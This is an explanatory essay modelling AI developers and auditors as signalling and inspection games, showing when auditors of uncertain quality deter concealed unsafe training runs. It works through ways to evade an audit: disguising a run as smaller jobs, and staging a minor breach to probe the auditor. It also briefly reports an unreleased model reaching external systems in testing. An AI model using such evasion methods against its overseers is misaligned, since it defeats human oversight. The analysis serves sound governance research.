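# Signalling games between AI developers and auditors whose competence is uncertain

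## Developers, auditors and what each does not know

A signalling game is a mathematical model of two parties, one of whom knows something that the other can only infer from the first one's behaviour. Economists use such games to study job applicants and employers, or firms and investors. Here the parties are an AI developer and an outside auditor who checks whether the developer follows its safety rules. The auditor knows how good it is at finding violations, but the developer does not. This matters to the developer because undetected violations bring no penalty.

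Suppose a developer is about to start a large training run. Its safety rules require it to keep the model off the internet while the model practises computer tasks. This slows the work, and a competitor is close behind. The developer could drop the isolation for the last three weeks and leave that period out of the records it gives the auditor, who will examine the company four months later. The managers can work out how much time this would save, but not whether this particular auditor would notice.

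In a training run, a developer adjusts a model's numerical parameters (its "weights") until the model performs well, often using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A model can do harm during this stage, before anyone outside the company has used it. In reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success, the model may run code and reach networks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. The case is evidence of danger before release, but not of concealment, because OpenAI announced the pause itself. Thieves can also copy weights from a badly protected computing cluster, and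 a company can use a model internally without ever selling it.

From here on, an unsafe training run means one that breaks a safety rule binding the developer, such as a required safeguard, test or declaration. A run that skips a required test counts as unsafe even if no harm follows, but a reckless run that no rule covers does not. Concealment means carrying out an unsafe run and hiding it from the auditor. Coverage by safety rules is uneven. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that company policies typically call for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with Californian and European law in mind, applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

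### What an auditor may see

In a third-party audit, a body outside the company examines a developer's models, training and safety practices. What the auditor can find depends first on what the company lets it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, each giving the auditor more access than the last.

| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | Undisclosed training runs |
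|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a test interface, an organisation chart, key staff, the company's own statements about training | Misses them, and any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate: months | Samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated computing power, safety documents, staff from several departments | Misses them, and long-running concealment |
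| 3, high: years | The models' internals, detailed logs and computing accounts, internal messages about safety | Finds major ones, if the computing accounts are adequate |
| 4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, inspections at short notice | Finds even relatively small ones |

The last column records expert judgement; nobody has measured these abilities. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level achievable immediately, expected the second within months, and described the top two as not yet feasible. The jump from the second level to the third comes largely from having a full account of chip time. A training run occupies chips for weeks, so a hidden run leaves a gap in that account. An auditor who sees only samples can find the gap only if it falls inside one of them.

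The developer knows all of this about its own audit, since it signed the contract and handed over the files. It is uncertain what the auditor will conclude from them.

### Competence and motivation

Accounting researchers have faced the same question for decades. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name DeAngelo's definition of 1981 as one of the two most cited: audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. This splits into two factors:

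detection probability = (chance of finding the run) × (chance of reporting it and getting action, once found)

The first factor depends on the auditor's competence and partly on their motivation, because an auditor who does not care will not look hard. The second factor depends on motivation.

An audit can fail because the auditor lacks either the skill to find a hidden training run or the willingness to report it. Suppose an eager, independent auditor receives the computing logs but employs nobody who can match chip hours to training jobs. The hidden run is logged under another project's name, and the auditor misses it. If this auditor has a 20 per cent chance of finding the run and a 90 per cent chance of reporting whatever it finds, its detection probability is 0.18. Now suppose a highly skilled auditor earns most of its revenue from this one client. It spots the ten missing days, accepts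 a manager's story about a hardware fault, and writes a clean report. With a 90 per cent chance of finding the run and a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, its detection probability is also 0.18. (These figures, like all those that follow in this section, are illustrative.) A developer deciding whether to conceal a run faces the same low risk of detection from both auditors, but improving them would require quite different measures.

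Both weaknesses have counterparts in current practice. Brundage and colleagues observe that the results of red-teaming vary with the skill of the testers, who attack a system to expose its flaws. They also observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

The models reduce this variety to two types. In game theory, a type is a fact about a player that the player knows and the other does not. A competent auditor is able and willing to find and report concealment, and has detection probability p_C. A weak auditor lacks the skill or the motivation, and has a lower detection probability, p_W. The assumption that auditors know their own type is more plausible for motivation than for skill, because a firm that has never encountered a well-hidden run may not know whether it would find one.

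The auditor, in turn, does not know whether the developer broke the rules. Economists call this a hidden action, because the developer chooses whether to do it. The auditor's quality is already fixed when the developer makes that choice.

### The signalling game

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard form of these games. One player, the sender, has a randomly drawn type and learns what it is. The sender then takes an action that the other player, the receiver, can observe. The receiver revises its estimate of the sender's type and then acts. Both players' payoffs may depend on the type and on both actions. In Michael Spence's classic example, a worker knows her own ability, but an employer sees only her education. Education can reveal ability because an able worker needs less effort to obtain it.

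In the audit game, the auditor is the sender and the developer is the receiver. The signal is the auditor's conduct, including whether it demands raw logs, how it follows up an odd answer, and what it lets pass. The developer observes this conduct and then decides whether to comply or conceal. The auditor need not intend to communicate anything, because Sobel's broader definition of signalling games covers any strategic setting in which players infer hidden information from their opponents' actions.

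The developer's belief, written μ, is the probability it assigns to the auditor being competent. Bayes' rule fixes how the belief should move. Say μ starts at 0.4, and that in its first month an auditor may order a full log check, matching every hour of chip time to a declared job. Competent auditors do so 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 20 per cent. Of 100 auditors, 40 are competent and 32 of those order the check; 60 are weak and 12 of those do. A developer who sees a check therefore faces one of 44 auditors, of whom 32 are competent, and its belief rises to 32/44, or about 0.73. In symbols:

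μ after a check = μ × P(check | competent) / [μ × P(check | competent) + (1 − μ) × P(check | weak)]

If the month passes without a check, 8 of the 56 auditors the developer could be facing are competent, so its belief that the auditor is competent falls to about 0.14.

However, auditors choose the 80 and the 20 themselves, and they may know how developers interpret those choices. A weak auditor who sees that log checks impress developers has a reason to order one for show. If many weak auditors do this, checks stop impressing developers. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium accounts for this feedback between auditors' choices and developers' beliefs. *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) defines it for signalling games with three conditions. Each type of sender chooses the signal that serves it best given the receiver's response, the receiver responds as well as it can given its belief, and that belief follows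 Bayes' rule after every signal that some type sends. After a signal that no type sends, the receiver must still respond as well as it can given some belief, but Bayes' rule does not determine which.

The following payoffs illustrate the kinds of equilibrium. Let the developer's compliance be worth 3 to either type of auditor, and concealment 0. A log check reduces a competent auditor's payoff by 1, and a weak auditor's by more because it has to hire outsiders. Assume the developer complies only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the auditor is competent.

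If ordering the check reduces a weak auditor's payoff by 4, the game has a separating equilibrium, in which the two types act differently. The competent auditor orders the check and gets a net payoff of 2. The weak auditor doesn't order it, because its net payoff would be −1. The developer therefore learns the auditor's type, so μ goes to 1 after a check and to 0 without one.

If a check costs a weak auditor only 2, weak auditors gain by copying competent ones, and the separating equilibrium fails. Universal checking is not an equilibrium either, because a check that everyone orders leaves μ at 0.4, so the developer conceals anyway and the auditors have wasted their money. There is a partly pooling equilibrium, in which the types act alike some of the time. Competent auditors always check and weak ones check one time in three, so μ after a check is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3. At that belief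 the developer is indifferent between complying and concealing, and complies after two checks in three. This makes weak auditors indifferent about checking, since 3 × 2/3 − 2 = 0.

There is also a pooling equilibrium, in which neither type of auditor checks. The developer's belief stays at 0.4 and it conceals. An auditor who ordered a check would gain nothing if the developer assumed it was only for show, and Bayes' rule does not rule out that belief, because the developer expected no checks. Wolitzky attributes the many equilibria often found in signalling games to this freedom in what the receiver may believe after an unexpected signal. The intuitive criterion of Cho and Kreps, one of the proposed ways to eliminate some of these equilibria, requires the receiver to put no weight on types that could not gain from the unexpected signal. It removes the pooling equilibrium when a check costs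 a weak auditor 4, because only a competent auditor could then gain from ordering one, but not when it costs 2.

Over 100 audits in this example, the developer complies in 40 on average under both the separating and the partly pooling equilibrium, though under the latter some of the compliance is with weak auditors who bluffed. Under the pooling equilibrium it complies in none, although the auditors are just as skilled.

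### The reverse direction, and the state of the literature

Other writers on AI and signalling make the developer the sender. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, includes agreeing to independent audits among the ways a company can express good intentions, and asks how easily a company could send such a signal without behaving accordingly. *Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four kinds: public commitments that tie the sender's hands, costs sunk at the outset, costs that continue over time (such as ongoing verification of chip use), and up-front costs that the sender can later recover. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, wants rewards for whistleblowers who expose false assurances, such as a lab deceptively choosing which model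 its auditors see. Developers' signals and auditors' signals depend on each other. Agreeing to an audit is evidence of good conduct only if a guilty developer would fear that audit, and such a developer has little to fear from an auditor it believes to be weak.

The signalling game in which the auditor is the sender comes from research on environmental enforcement. At the start of the 1990s, Güth and Pethig's *Illegal pollution and monitoring of unknown quality* modelled a polluting firm unsure whether its controller was qualified and motivated enough to catch it. No published model appears to apply their game to AI training runs, and related work is recent and limited.

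*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a similarly structured example about attack and defence. An attacker who cannot tell a strong defender from a weak one chooses a minor attack, which has an expected payoff of 3/2, compared with 1/2 for a major attack and 1 for no attack. Once an AI system that knows the defender's type can disclose it publicly, the attacker infers from silence that the defender is weak and launches the major attack.

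*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) models a developer who submits a benign or malicious add-on for an AI agent and an auditor who votes truthfully or takes a bribe. Truthful voting is the better choice because the penalty for a wrong vote exceeds the reward for a right one, which exceeds the bribe. The model assumes that a truthful vote is correct, so it covers only the auditor's motivation. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies audits of whether an operator has removed the influence of particular data from a model. It assumes complete information and simultaneous choices, so the operator has no hidden auditor type to learn about and cannot observe the auditor before acting.

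## When an auditor of unknown quality deters concealment

The developer in the signalling examples complied only if it was at least two-thirds sure of facing a competent auditor. That threshold was an assumption, but we can derive one from what the developer stands to gain and lose. The developer who could drop the isolation for three weeks and hide this from its auditor would gain G, which is mostly the value of the time saved. If the auditor found the violation and someone acted on the finding, the developer would lose F, which may include fines, a forced retraining and lost customers. It keeps G either way, so concealment is worth G if it succeeds and G − F if it fails, while compliance is worth zero.

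Economists have reasoned about offenders in this way since Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives the standard version for a polluting firm, which complies if the cost of doing so is no more than the probability of inspection times the fine. A developer unsure of its auditor has to average over the two types:

expected detection = μ × p_C + (1 − μ) × p_W

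It complies when expected detection × F is greater than G. At the cutoff belief the two are equal, so μ × (p_C − p_W) = G/F − p_W, and therefore:

μ* = (G/F − p_W) / (p_C − p_W)

For example, let G be 30 and F be 100. Only their ratio, G/F = 0.3, matters. Suppose a competent auditor detects a concealed run with probability 0.6, and a weak auditor detects one with probability 0.1. The cutoff is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.4. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in later examples unless a source is named.)

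| Belief μ | Expected detection | Expected penalty | Net gain from concealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 20 | Conceal |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 20 | 10 | Conceal |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 30 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 35 | −5 | Comply |
| 1 | 0.60 | 60 | −30 | Comply |

The auditor's actual type does not affect the developer's decision. A developer that puts the probability that its auditor is competent at 0.2 conceals even if the auditor is competent, and the auditor then catches it 60 per cent of the time.

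The cutoff lies between 0 and 1 only if G/F lies between the two detection probabilities. If G were 8, even an auditor that the developer knew to be weak would deter it, and if G were 70, no auditor would. A gain of about 43 gives the two-thirds cutoff used in the earlier examples. With G at 30, raising F from 100 to 150 lowers the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.2. Raising p_W from 0.1 to 0.2 instead lowers it to 0.25, and once p_W exceeds 0.3 the developer complies whatever it believes, which is the basis of the argument for minimum detection levels. Raising p_C by twice as much, from 0.6 to 0.8, lowers the cutoff only to about 0.29.

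Suppose 100 developers each believe their auditor has a 0.2 probability of being competent, and 20 of the auditors are. All 100 developers conceal, and on average 80 of them receive clean reports. A regulator could easily take those reports as evidence of compliance. Heyes notes that environmental agencies usually classify a polluter as compliant unless the agency has shown otherwise. He cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3 per cent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

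The calculation treats concealment as all or nothing. Heyes explains that when a firm can choose how far to break a rule, the level of the penalty affects whether it breaks the rule at all, while the extent of the violation depends on how quickly the expected penalty rises as the violation grows. If hiding six weeks carries the same F and the same risk of detection as hiding three, a developer that conceals anything will hide six.

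### Average detection and attitudes to risk

Suppose the developer with a belief of 0.5 learned that its auditor was middling, with a detection probability of 0.35. Its expected penalty would still be 35, and it would still comply. For a risk-neutral developer making a single decision, uncertainty about the auditor affects the decision only if it changes the average detection probability.

A risk-averse developer gives up concealment at a lower average detection probability, because it dislikes the gamble between G and G − F. Suppose it has assets of 100 and its utility is the square root of its wealth, so each extra million matters less than the one before. It then complies once expected detection exceeds about 0.24, and the cutoff belief falls from 0.4 to about 0.27. But it still treats a known detection probability of 0.35 the same as an uncertain one that averages 0.35, because both give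 the same chance of the same loss.

Uncertainty about μ can itself deter concealment if the developer is ambiguity-averse, meaning that it does not trust any single value of μ and gives extra weight to the least favourable. Suppose it knows only that μ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If it plans for the worst, it acts on 0.5 and complies, whereas it would conceal if it acted on the midpoint, 0.3. An optimistic developer would act on 0.1 and conceal, so vagueness about auditors deters only cautious developers.

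Fines deter a firm less when it has few assets. Heyes describes firms that are "judgement proof" because a fine cannot take more than they own, and large corporations that move hazardous work into subsidiaries with few assets. If a subsidiary worth 40 carried out the training run and the parent company kept the gain, F would be at most 40 and G/F at least 0.75, so even certainty that the auditor was competent would not deter concealment.

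Averages can also mislead when the same auditor examines the same period more than once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has a 0.8 probability of spotting a deficiency in any control inspected. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit, and 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.69, over three annual audits. The resulting recommendation is to raise the detection rate or aim inspections at the most likely problems, rather than add auditors.

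That formula assumes that audits are independent, but an auditor who lacks the skill to find a hidden run in the first year will probably still lack it in the third. Three independent audits, each with a detection probability of 0.35, would catch the run 73 per cent of the time. If the same auditor returns each year and is equally likely to be competent or weak, with the same average detection probability, three audits catch it only 60 per cent of the time, because a weak auditor misses it all three times in 73 per cent of cases. A developer that used the average and treated the audits as independent would overestimate its risk of being caught.

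### Findings without consequences, and false alarms

The analysis so far assumes that a competent auditor's finding always leads to action. If the auditor or the regulator does not act on half the findings, p_C falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Even a developer certain of facing a competent auditor would then expect to lose 30 for a gain of 30, so the cutoff rises to 1. Doubling F would bring the cutoff back to 0.4, assuming that the weak auditor's detection probability also halves.

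Developers can also influence these probabilities. They may contest a finding. Heyes cites William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, as saying that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. Developers may also invest beforehand in what Heyes calls "uninspectability", as when a factory adds harmless areas to waste inspectors' time. Suppose an AI developer spends 3 on disguising its run as several smaller jobs, which reduces p_C from 0.6 to 0.4. At a belief of 0.5, expected detection falls from 0.35 to 0.25, and concealment yields 30 − 3 − 25 = 2 instead of a loss of 5.

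The disguise saves 10 in expected penalties when F is 100 and 20 when F is 200, so higher penalties make it more attractive. In Heyes's model, raising fines or inspecting more often can worsen a firm's environmental performance for this reason. He favours more thorough, less frequent inspections, because thoroughness reduces what the firm gains from concealment.

An auditor may also accuse an honest developer, perhaps by mistaking a hardware fault for a missing training run. If this happens with probability α and the developer suffers the full penalty, compliance is worth −αF rather than zero. Writing p for expected detection, the developer complies when −αF is greater than G − pF, or:

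(p − α) × F > G

If both types of auditor have a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the cutoff belief rises from 0.4 to 0.5. At a rate of 0.1, it rises to 0.6, and the weak auditor contributes nothing to deterrence because it accuses honest and dishonest developers equally often. An auditor who accused every developer would likewise deter nobody, despite having a perfect detection rate.

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) contains the same condition and traces it to work by Png in 1986. For a risk-neutral offender, one more wrongful conviction weakens deterrence as much as one more wrongful acquittal. For a risk-averse offender, such as the square-root developer, the wrongful conviction weakens deterrence more. A mistaken penalty takes all of that developer's assets, while a correct penalty for concealment leaves it with the 30 it gained. A percentage point of false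 alarms therefore weakens deterrence about 1.7 times as much as a percentage point of missed detections.

Rizzolli and Stanca tested this in two laboratory experiments in which participants could steal from one another and the probability of each error varied. Both errors weakened deterrence, but wrongful punishment weakened it more. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the expected utility gain from stealing constant, so they found no sign of a separate aversion to injustice. Companies may not behave like people deciding whether to commit a petty theft, but the experiments suggest that false alarms weaken deterrence as well as being unfair.

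### When the inspector chooses whether to look

In the calculation so far, the developer is unsure how good its auditor is, and the auditor makes no choices. In the classic inspection game, everyone knows how good the inspector is, and the inspector decides whether to inspect. Such games began with the analysis of arms control in the 1960s, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir recount in *Inspection Games* (1995).

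Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, describes a version with an athlete and a doping enforcer. In audit terms, an inspection costs the inspector c and always reveals a violation. An undetected violation causes harm H, which the inspector cares about, and detection reverses that harm. The two sides choose at the same time. An inspector who is sure the developer will comply does not inspect, to save the cost. A developer that expects no inspection conceals, and an inspector who expects concealment inspects, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium.

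The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that each side acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. Let δ be the probability of inspection and q the probability of concealment. The developer is indifferent when G = δF. The inspector is indifferent when the cost of inspecting equals the harm it expects to reverse, so c = qH. Hence:

δ = G/F and q = c/H

With G = 30, F = 100, c = 10 and H = 50, the inspector inspects 30 per cent of the time and the developer conceals 20 per cent of the time. If F doubles to 200, the inspection rate falls to 15 per cent, but the concealment rate stays at 20 per cent. If concealment fell below that level, inspection would cost more than it was worth, and the inspector would stop until concealment rose again.

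Greater inspector skill reduces violations in this game, unlike a higher fine. If an inspection catches a concealed run with a known probability of 0.6 instead of 1, the inspector must inspect half the time. The developer then conceals a third of the time, because each inspection reverses less harm for the same cost. An inspector with a detection probability of 0.1 never inspects, because an inspection would cost 10 and prevent an expected harm of at most 5.

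*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same structure inside AI training, where one model (the "solver") answers questions and another (the "auditor") decides whether to flag the answers for checking. At equilibrium, a harsher penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate, while the solver's rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. The paper also shows that the system does not generally settle at this equilibrium, so its method adjusts both models' rewards during training. On a small coding model, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52 per cent. This result supports the training method but is not evidence about how companies respond to audits.

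Fines are weak in the inspection game because the inspector decides afresh each time whether to inspect. If it can commit to inspecting with a probability above G/F (here 0.3), concealment is always the worse choice for the developer, so it complies. Becker analysed this case. For inspections spread over time, von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds that the inspector can commit to the same randomised schedule it would have used without commitment. The other side then stops randomising between violating and complying, and complies as long as inspections remain.

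Commitment also works with imperfect tests. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, let the inspector announce beforehand which observations will trigger an alarm, as various international safeguards systems do. Compliance then depends on a balance of missed detections and false alarms like the one above, except that a false alarm harms the accused less than a justified one. Suppose an honest developer loses 40 instead of 100 after a false alarm because a second look clears it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a belief of 0.5, the expected loss is 35 from concealment and 2 from honesty. The difference of 33 still exceeds a gain of 30 from concealment.

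A law that requires an audit every year provides part of this commitment, because nobody can cancel the audit just because the developer is probably honest. Handing audits to an independent authority may have a similar effect, according to work by Melumad and Mookherjee that Kirstein cites. However, a yearly requirement does not determine how thoroughly the auditor looks. An auditor who expects to find nothing can read fewer logs, which brings back the inspection game in a less visible form.

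### Deciding what to do with an imperfect test

In Kirstein's own model, inspection costs the enforcer nothing, but the test sometimes clears a guilty athlete or incriminates an innocent one. The enforcer prefers to punish the guilty and spare the innocent, and decides whether to punish after seeing the result. Such an enforcer cannot deter all doping. If it were certain that the athlete was clean, it would dismiss any positive result as a false alarm, and an athlete who foresaw this would dope.

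The model has three equilibria. Suppose the test has the competent auditor's detection probability of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, G is still 30 and F still 100, and the enforcer cares equally about punishing the guilty and sparing the innocent. In what Kirstein calls the lenient equilibrium, the enforcer never punishes after a negative result and punishes about 55 per cent of the time after a positive one, and compliance is about 92 per cent. In the draconian equilibrium, the enforcer punishes after every positive result and about 45 per cent of negative ones. Compliance is only 30 per cent because honesty offers so little protection against punishment. In the tyrannic equilibrium, the enforcer punishes everyone and nobody complies.

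Larger penalties do not increase compliance in any of the three equilibria. Better tests increase it in the lenient equilibrium but reduce it in the draconian one. Full compliance is possible only with a perfect test, and Kirstein concludes that even small error rates may sharply reduce compliance. That conclusion may be too strong for the lenient equilibrium, where compliance approaches 100 per cent as false alarms become rare.

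The result also depends heavily on the enforcer's discretion. In the same example, a binding rule to punish after every positive result and never after a negative one would make (p − α)F equal to 55, well above the gain of 30, so every developer would comply. A regulator might find this rule hard to sustain, because it would punish 5 honest developers in every 100 even though everyone knew they were honest.

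### An AI audit game with a known auditor

In the data-removal game of *Governing AI Forgetting*, the operator chooses how thoroughly to remove the data's influence from its model, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run. The parameter ε measures how much influence may remain, with zero meaning complete removal. More thorough removal makes the model less accurate. With m independent tests, the auditor's detection probability is roughly:

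1 − e^(−mε)

At ε = 0.5, one test catches the operator 39 per cent of the time and three tests 78 per cent. Both sides know the formula. It assumes the most powerful test the theory allows, so every auditor in the model is as competent as possible.

Higher fines improve compliance here, unlike in the classic inspection game. One reason is that the auditor counts fines as revenue, so a higher fine makes testing more worthwhile. If the auditor in the classic game also counts fines as revenue, the concealment rate becomes q = c/(H + F), and doubling F from 100 to 200 reduces it from about 7 per cent to 4. In simulations where a test costs 1, however, removal improves sharply only until the fine reaches about 2, then levels off. These simulations used a classifier with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 images of handwritten digits, so they are weak evidence about large models.

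The auditor may also run fewer tests as deletion requests increase. With a fine of 20, this begins once requests cover about 4.5 per cent of the data. The operator responds to the growing burden by removing data less thoroughly, which makes each test more likely to catch it.

The model also covers both secret audits and audits in which the auditor announces the number of tests in advance. Announcing always raises the auditor's overall payoff, but it does not always improve compliance. An auditor that cares enough about revenue commits to fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the operator responds by removing less data. Commitment brought full compliance in Becker's case because the inspection rate was high enough to deter violations, but an auditor that chooses its own rate may prefer a lower one.

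## Small test violations and what the auditor's response reveals

A developer whose choice depends on how competent it thinks the auditor is has a reason to learn more about the auditor before risking a large run. Published enforcement records help little, because a low number of detections may mean either that strict monitoring has left few offenders to catch or that lax monitoring has missed most of them, as Buechel and Muehlheusser point out in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (2016). Outsiders have the same trouble judging an anti-doping agency by the number of athletes it catches. But a developer that deliberately breaks a minor rule knows that a violation took place, so it can learn something about the auditor from the response or the lack of one.

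### The polluting firm's "accident"

Güth and Pethig built their model around such a test. A firm can save money by releasing its waste illegally, and a controller of unknown quality has the job of preventing this. The two sides move in turn:

1. The firm decides whether to stage a small, deliberate "exploratory pollution accident".
2. If it does, the controller decides whether to respond with a thorough investigation.
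3. The firm decides whether to dispose of its waste legally or illegally.

The controller's response is the signal. In some equilibria it reveals the controller's type, and in others it doesn't, because both types respond alike.

In Güth and Pethig's game, the inspector's type is hidden and the suspect tries to learn it. In other inspection games, the party under inspection has the hidden type. In *Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations* (2018), for example, travellers know their own types and may send a false signal to get a service meant for others. The highway operator sees only the signal and decides whom to inspect.

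An AI developer could follow the same sequence. In January it files safety test results nine days late, or runs a two-day training job without declaring it. By March the auditor has either demanded the logs or taken no action. In April the developer decides whether to remove the isolation from its large run and hide that it has done so.

A late filing and an undeclared computing job reveal different things about an auditor. Every auditor notices a late filing, so the response mostly shows how far the auditor is willing and equipped to pursue it. An undeclared job tests whether the auditor can detect a violation at all. An eager auditor who cannot read computing logs might respond firmly to the late filing and never notice the job.

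### Testing an auditor with a good reputation

The following example uses a late filing, with illustrative numbers that do not come from Güth and Pethig. The large run has the same payoffs as before: concealment gains 30, the penalty is 100, and a competent auditor detects concealment with probability 0.6, a weak one with probability 0.1. A developer that conceals therefore gains 20 on average if it knows the auditor is weak, and loses 30 on average if it knows the auditor is competent. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it expects to lose 5, so without further information it complies.

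Filing late saves the developer nothing, and if the auditor investigates, the developer incurs a small penalty, s. The auditor's payoffs are the same as in the earlier log check. It gains 3 if the developer complies on the large run, and a thorough investigation lowers a competent auditor's payoff by 1 and a weak auditor's by more.

Suppose the investigation costs a weak auditor 4. That exceeds anything it could gain, so it stays silent. If the developer takes silence as proof of weakness, a competent auditor investigates, since this costs 1 and secures compliance worth 3. A developer that hears nothing then knows its auditor is weak, conceals the large run and earns 20. One that receives an inquiry pays s and complies. Each outcome has a probability of one half:

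expected gain from testing = 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × s = 10 − s/2

Testing the auditor leaves the developer better off on average if the penalty s is below 20. With a penalty of 5, the developer gains 7.5 on average, compared with nothing for complying without a test. Of 100 such developers, all would comply if they had no way to test, but 50 conceal after the test shows them that their auditor is weak.

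If investigating lowers a weak auditor's payoff by only 2, it does better to investigate, as competent auditors do. When every auditor investigates, the developer learns nothing from an inquiry, so its belief that the auditor is competent stays at 0.5 and it complies. A weak auditor then gets a net payoff of 1, compared with 0 if it stayed silent and the developer took the silence as a sign of weakness. The developer has no reason to test, because it would lose s and learn nothing.

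In another equilibrium, both types of auditor stay silent. The developer expects this, so silence leaves its belief at 0.5 and it complies, which gives both types of auditor a payoff of 3. This equilibrium exists whether investigating lowers a weak auditor's payoff by 2 or by 4. With a reduction of 4, the same payoffs therefore allow both an equilibrium in which half the developers hide a large run and one in which none do.

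### Testing an auditor with a poor reputation

Without a test, a developer who puts the probability that the auditor is competent at 0.2 conceals and expects to gain 10. If only competent auditors investigate, a test changes the expected gain to 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × s, or 16 − 0.2s, which is higher if s is below 30. The test also reduces concealment here, because 20 of every 100 developers receive an inquiry and comply, whereas all 100 would have concealed without the test.

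When an investigation costs weak auditors 2, they imitate competent ones only some of the time, as with the log checks. Let r be the probability that a weak auditor investigates. The developer's belief after an inquiry is then:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × r)

After an inquiry, the developer's belief that the auditor is competent equals the cutoff of 0.4 when weak auditors inquire into small breaches at a rate of r = 0.375. At that rate, 100 small breaches lead to 20 inquiries from competent auditors and 30 from weak ones, and the developer is indifferent between complying and concealing after an inquiry.

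The developer must again comply after two-thirds of inquiries to keep weak auditors indifferent, since 3 × 2/3 − 2 = 0. A competent auditor then gets 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1 from an inquiry, so it always investigates. Of the 50 developers who receive an inquiry, about 33 comply and 17 conceal. The 50 who receive no inquiry know that their auditor is weak, so they conceal.

How often a developer complies after an inquiry therefore depends on the auditor's payoffs, not the developer's. Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher (2003), in *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing*, explain the same feature in a model of doping, where each player randomises to keep the others indifferent. A larger fine still raises total compliance, because it lets weak auditors bluff more often. If F rises from 100 to 120, the cutoff falls to 0.3 and weak auditors can bluff 58 per cent of the time. Developers still comply after two inquiries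 in three, but more developers receive an inquiry, so total compliance rises from 33 to 44 in 100.

Bluffing also removes the developer's reason to test. Half the time the developer hears nothing and earns 20. The other half it receives an inquiry, pays the penalty s, and can earn at most zero on the large run. Its expected payoff is 10 − s/2, compared with 10 for concealing without a test, so any penalty makes testing the worse choice. The inquiry leaves the developer indifferent between its options, so it never helps the developer avoid a mistake. This pattern of bluffing therefore matters mainly after breaches that happen for some other reason, such as an oversight.

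The table sets the penalty for the small breach at 5.

| Belief before the breach | Cost of investigating to a weak auditor | Auditors who investigate | Developers in 100 who conceal the large run after the breach | Expected gain with the breach (without it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Competent only | 50 | 7.5 (0) |
| 0.5 | 2 | All | 0 | −5 (0) |
| 0.5 | 2 or 4 | None | 0 | 0 (0) |
| 0.2 | 4 | Competent only | 80 | 15 (10) |
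| 0.2 | 2 | Competent, and 37.5% of weak | 67 | 7.5 (10) |
| 0.2 | 2 or 4 | None | 100 | 10 (10) |

At a belief of 0.5, there is one more equilibrium, in which competent auditors investigate a third of the time, weak auditors never investigate, and about 28% of developers conceal.

Güth and Pethig's analysis has four main scenarios, named in Pethig's *Conflicts and Cooperation in Managing Environmental Resources* (1992), which contains their chapter. In the "polluter's paradise", both types of controller shirk and the firm disposes of its waste illegally, as in the last row of the table. In the "signaling scenarios", the firm stages an accident, and pollutes if it finds the controller is unqualified, as in the rows where only competent auditors investigate. In the "controller's paradise", efficient control prevents all illegal pollution. The row where all auditors investigate has a similar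 outcome, though partly because weak auditors are bluffing. The "constrained polluter's paradise" has an intermediate amount of illegal pollution. The example also has an intermediate outcome, because both sides randomise.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Güth and Pethig found several equilibria even within a single scenario, and they concede that this weakens the model's predictive power. *Equilibrium Selection and Simple Signaling Games* (Mitzkewitz, 2017) describes two ways game theorists deal with this problem. One is refinement, which adds requirements about what a player may sensibly believe after an unexpected move. The other is selection, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed in a 1988 book. They held that every game should have exactly one solution, and argued for this by imagining an expert whom the players consult separately and who must recommend strategies from the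 same equilibrium.

Güth and Pethig begin with a refinement called uniform perfectness, which supposes that every player chooses each unintended option by mistake with the same tiny probability, ε. An equilibrium is uniformly perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these error-prone games as ε shrinks to zero. Because both types of auditor make mistakes equally often, an unexpected move by the auditor leaves the developer's prior belief about the auditor's type unchanged.

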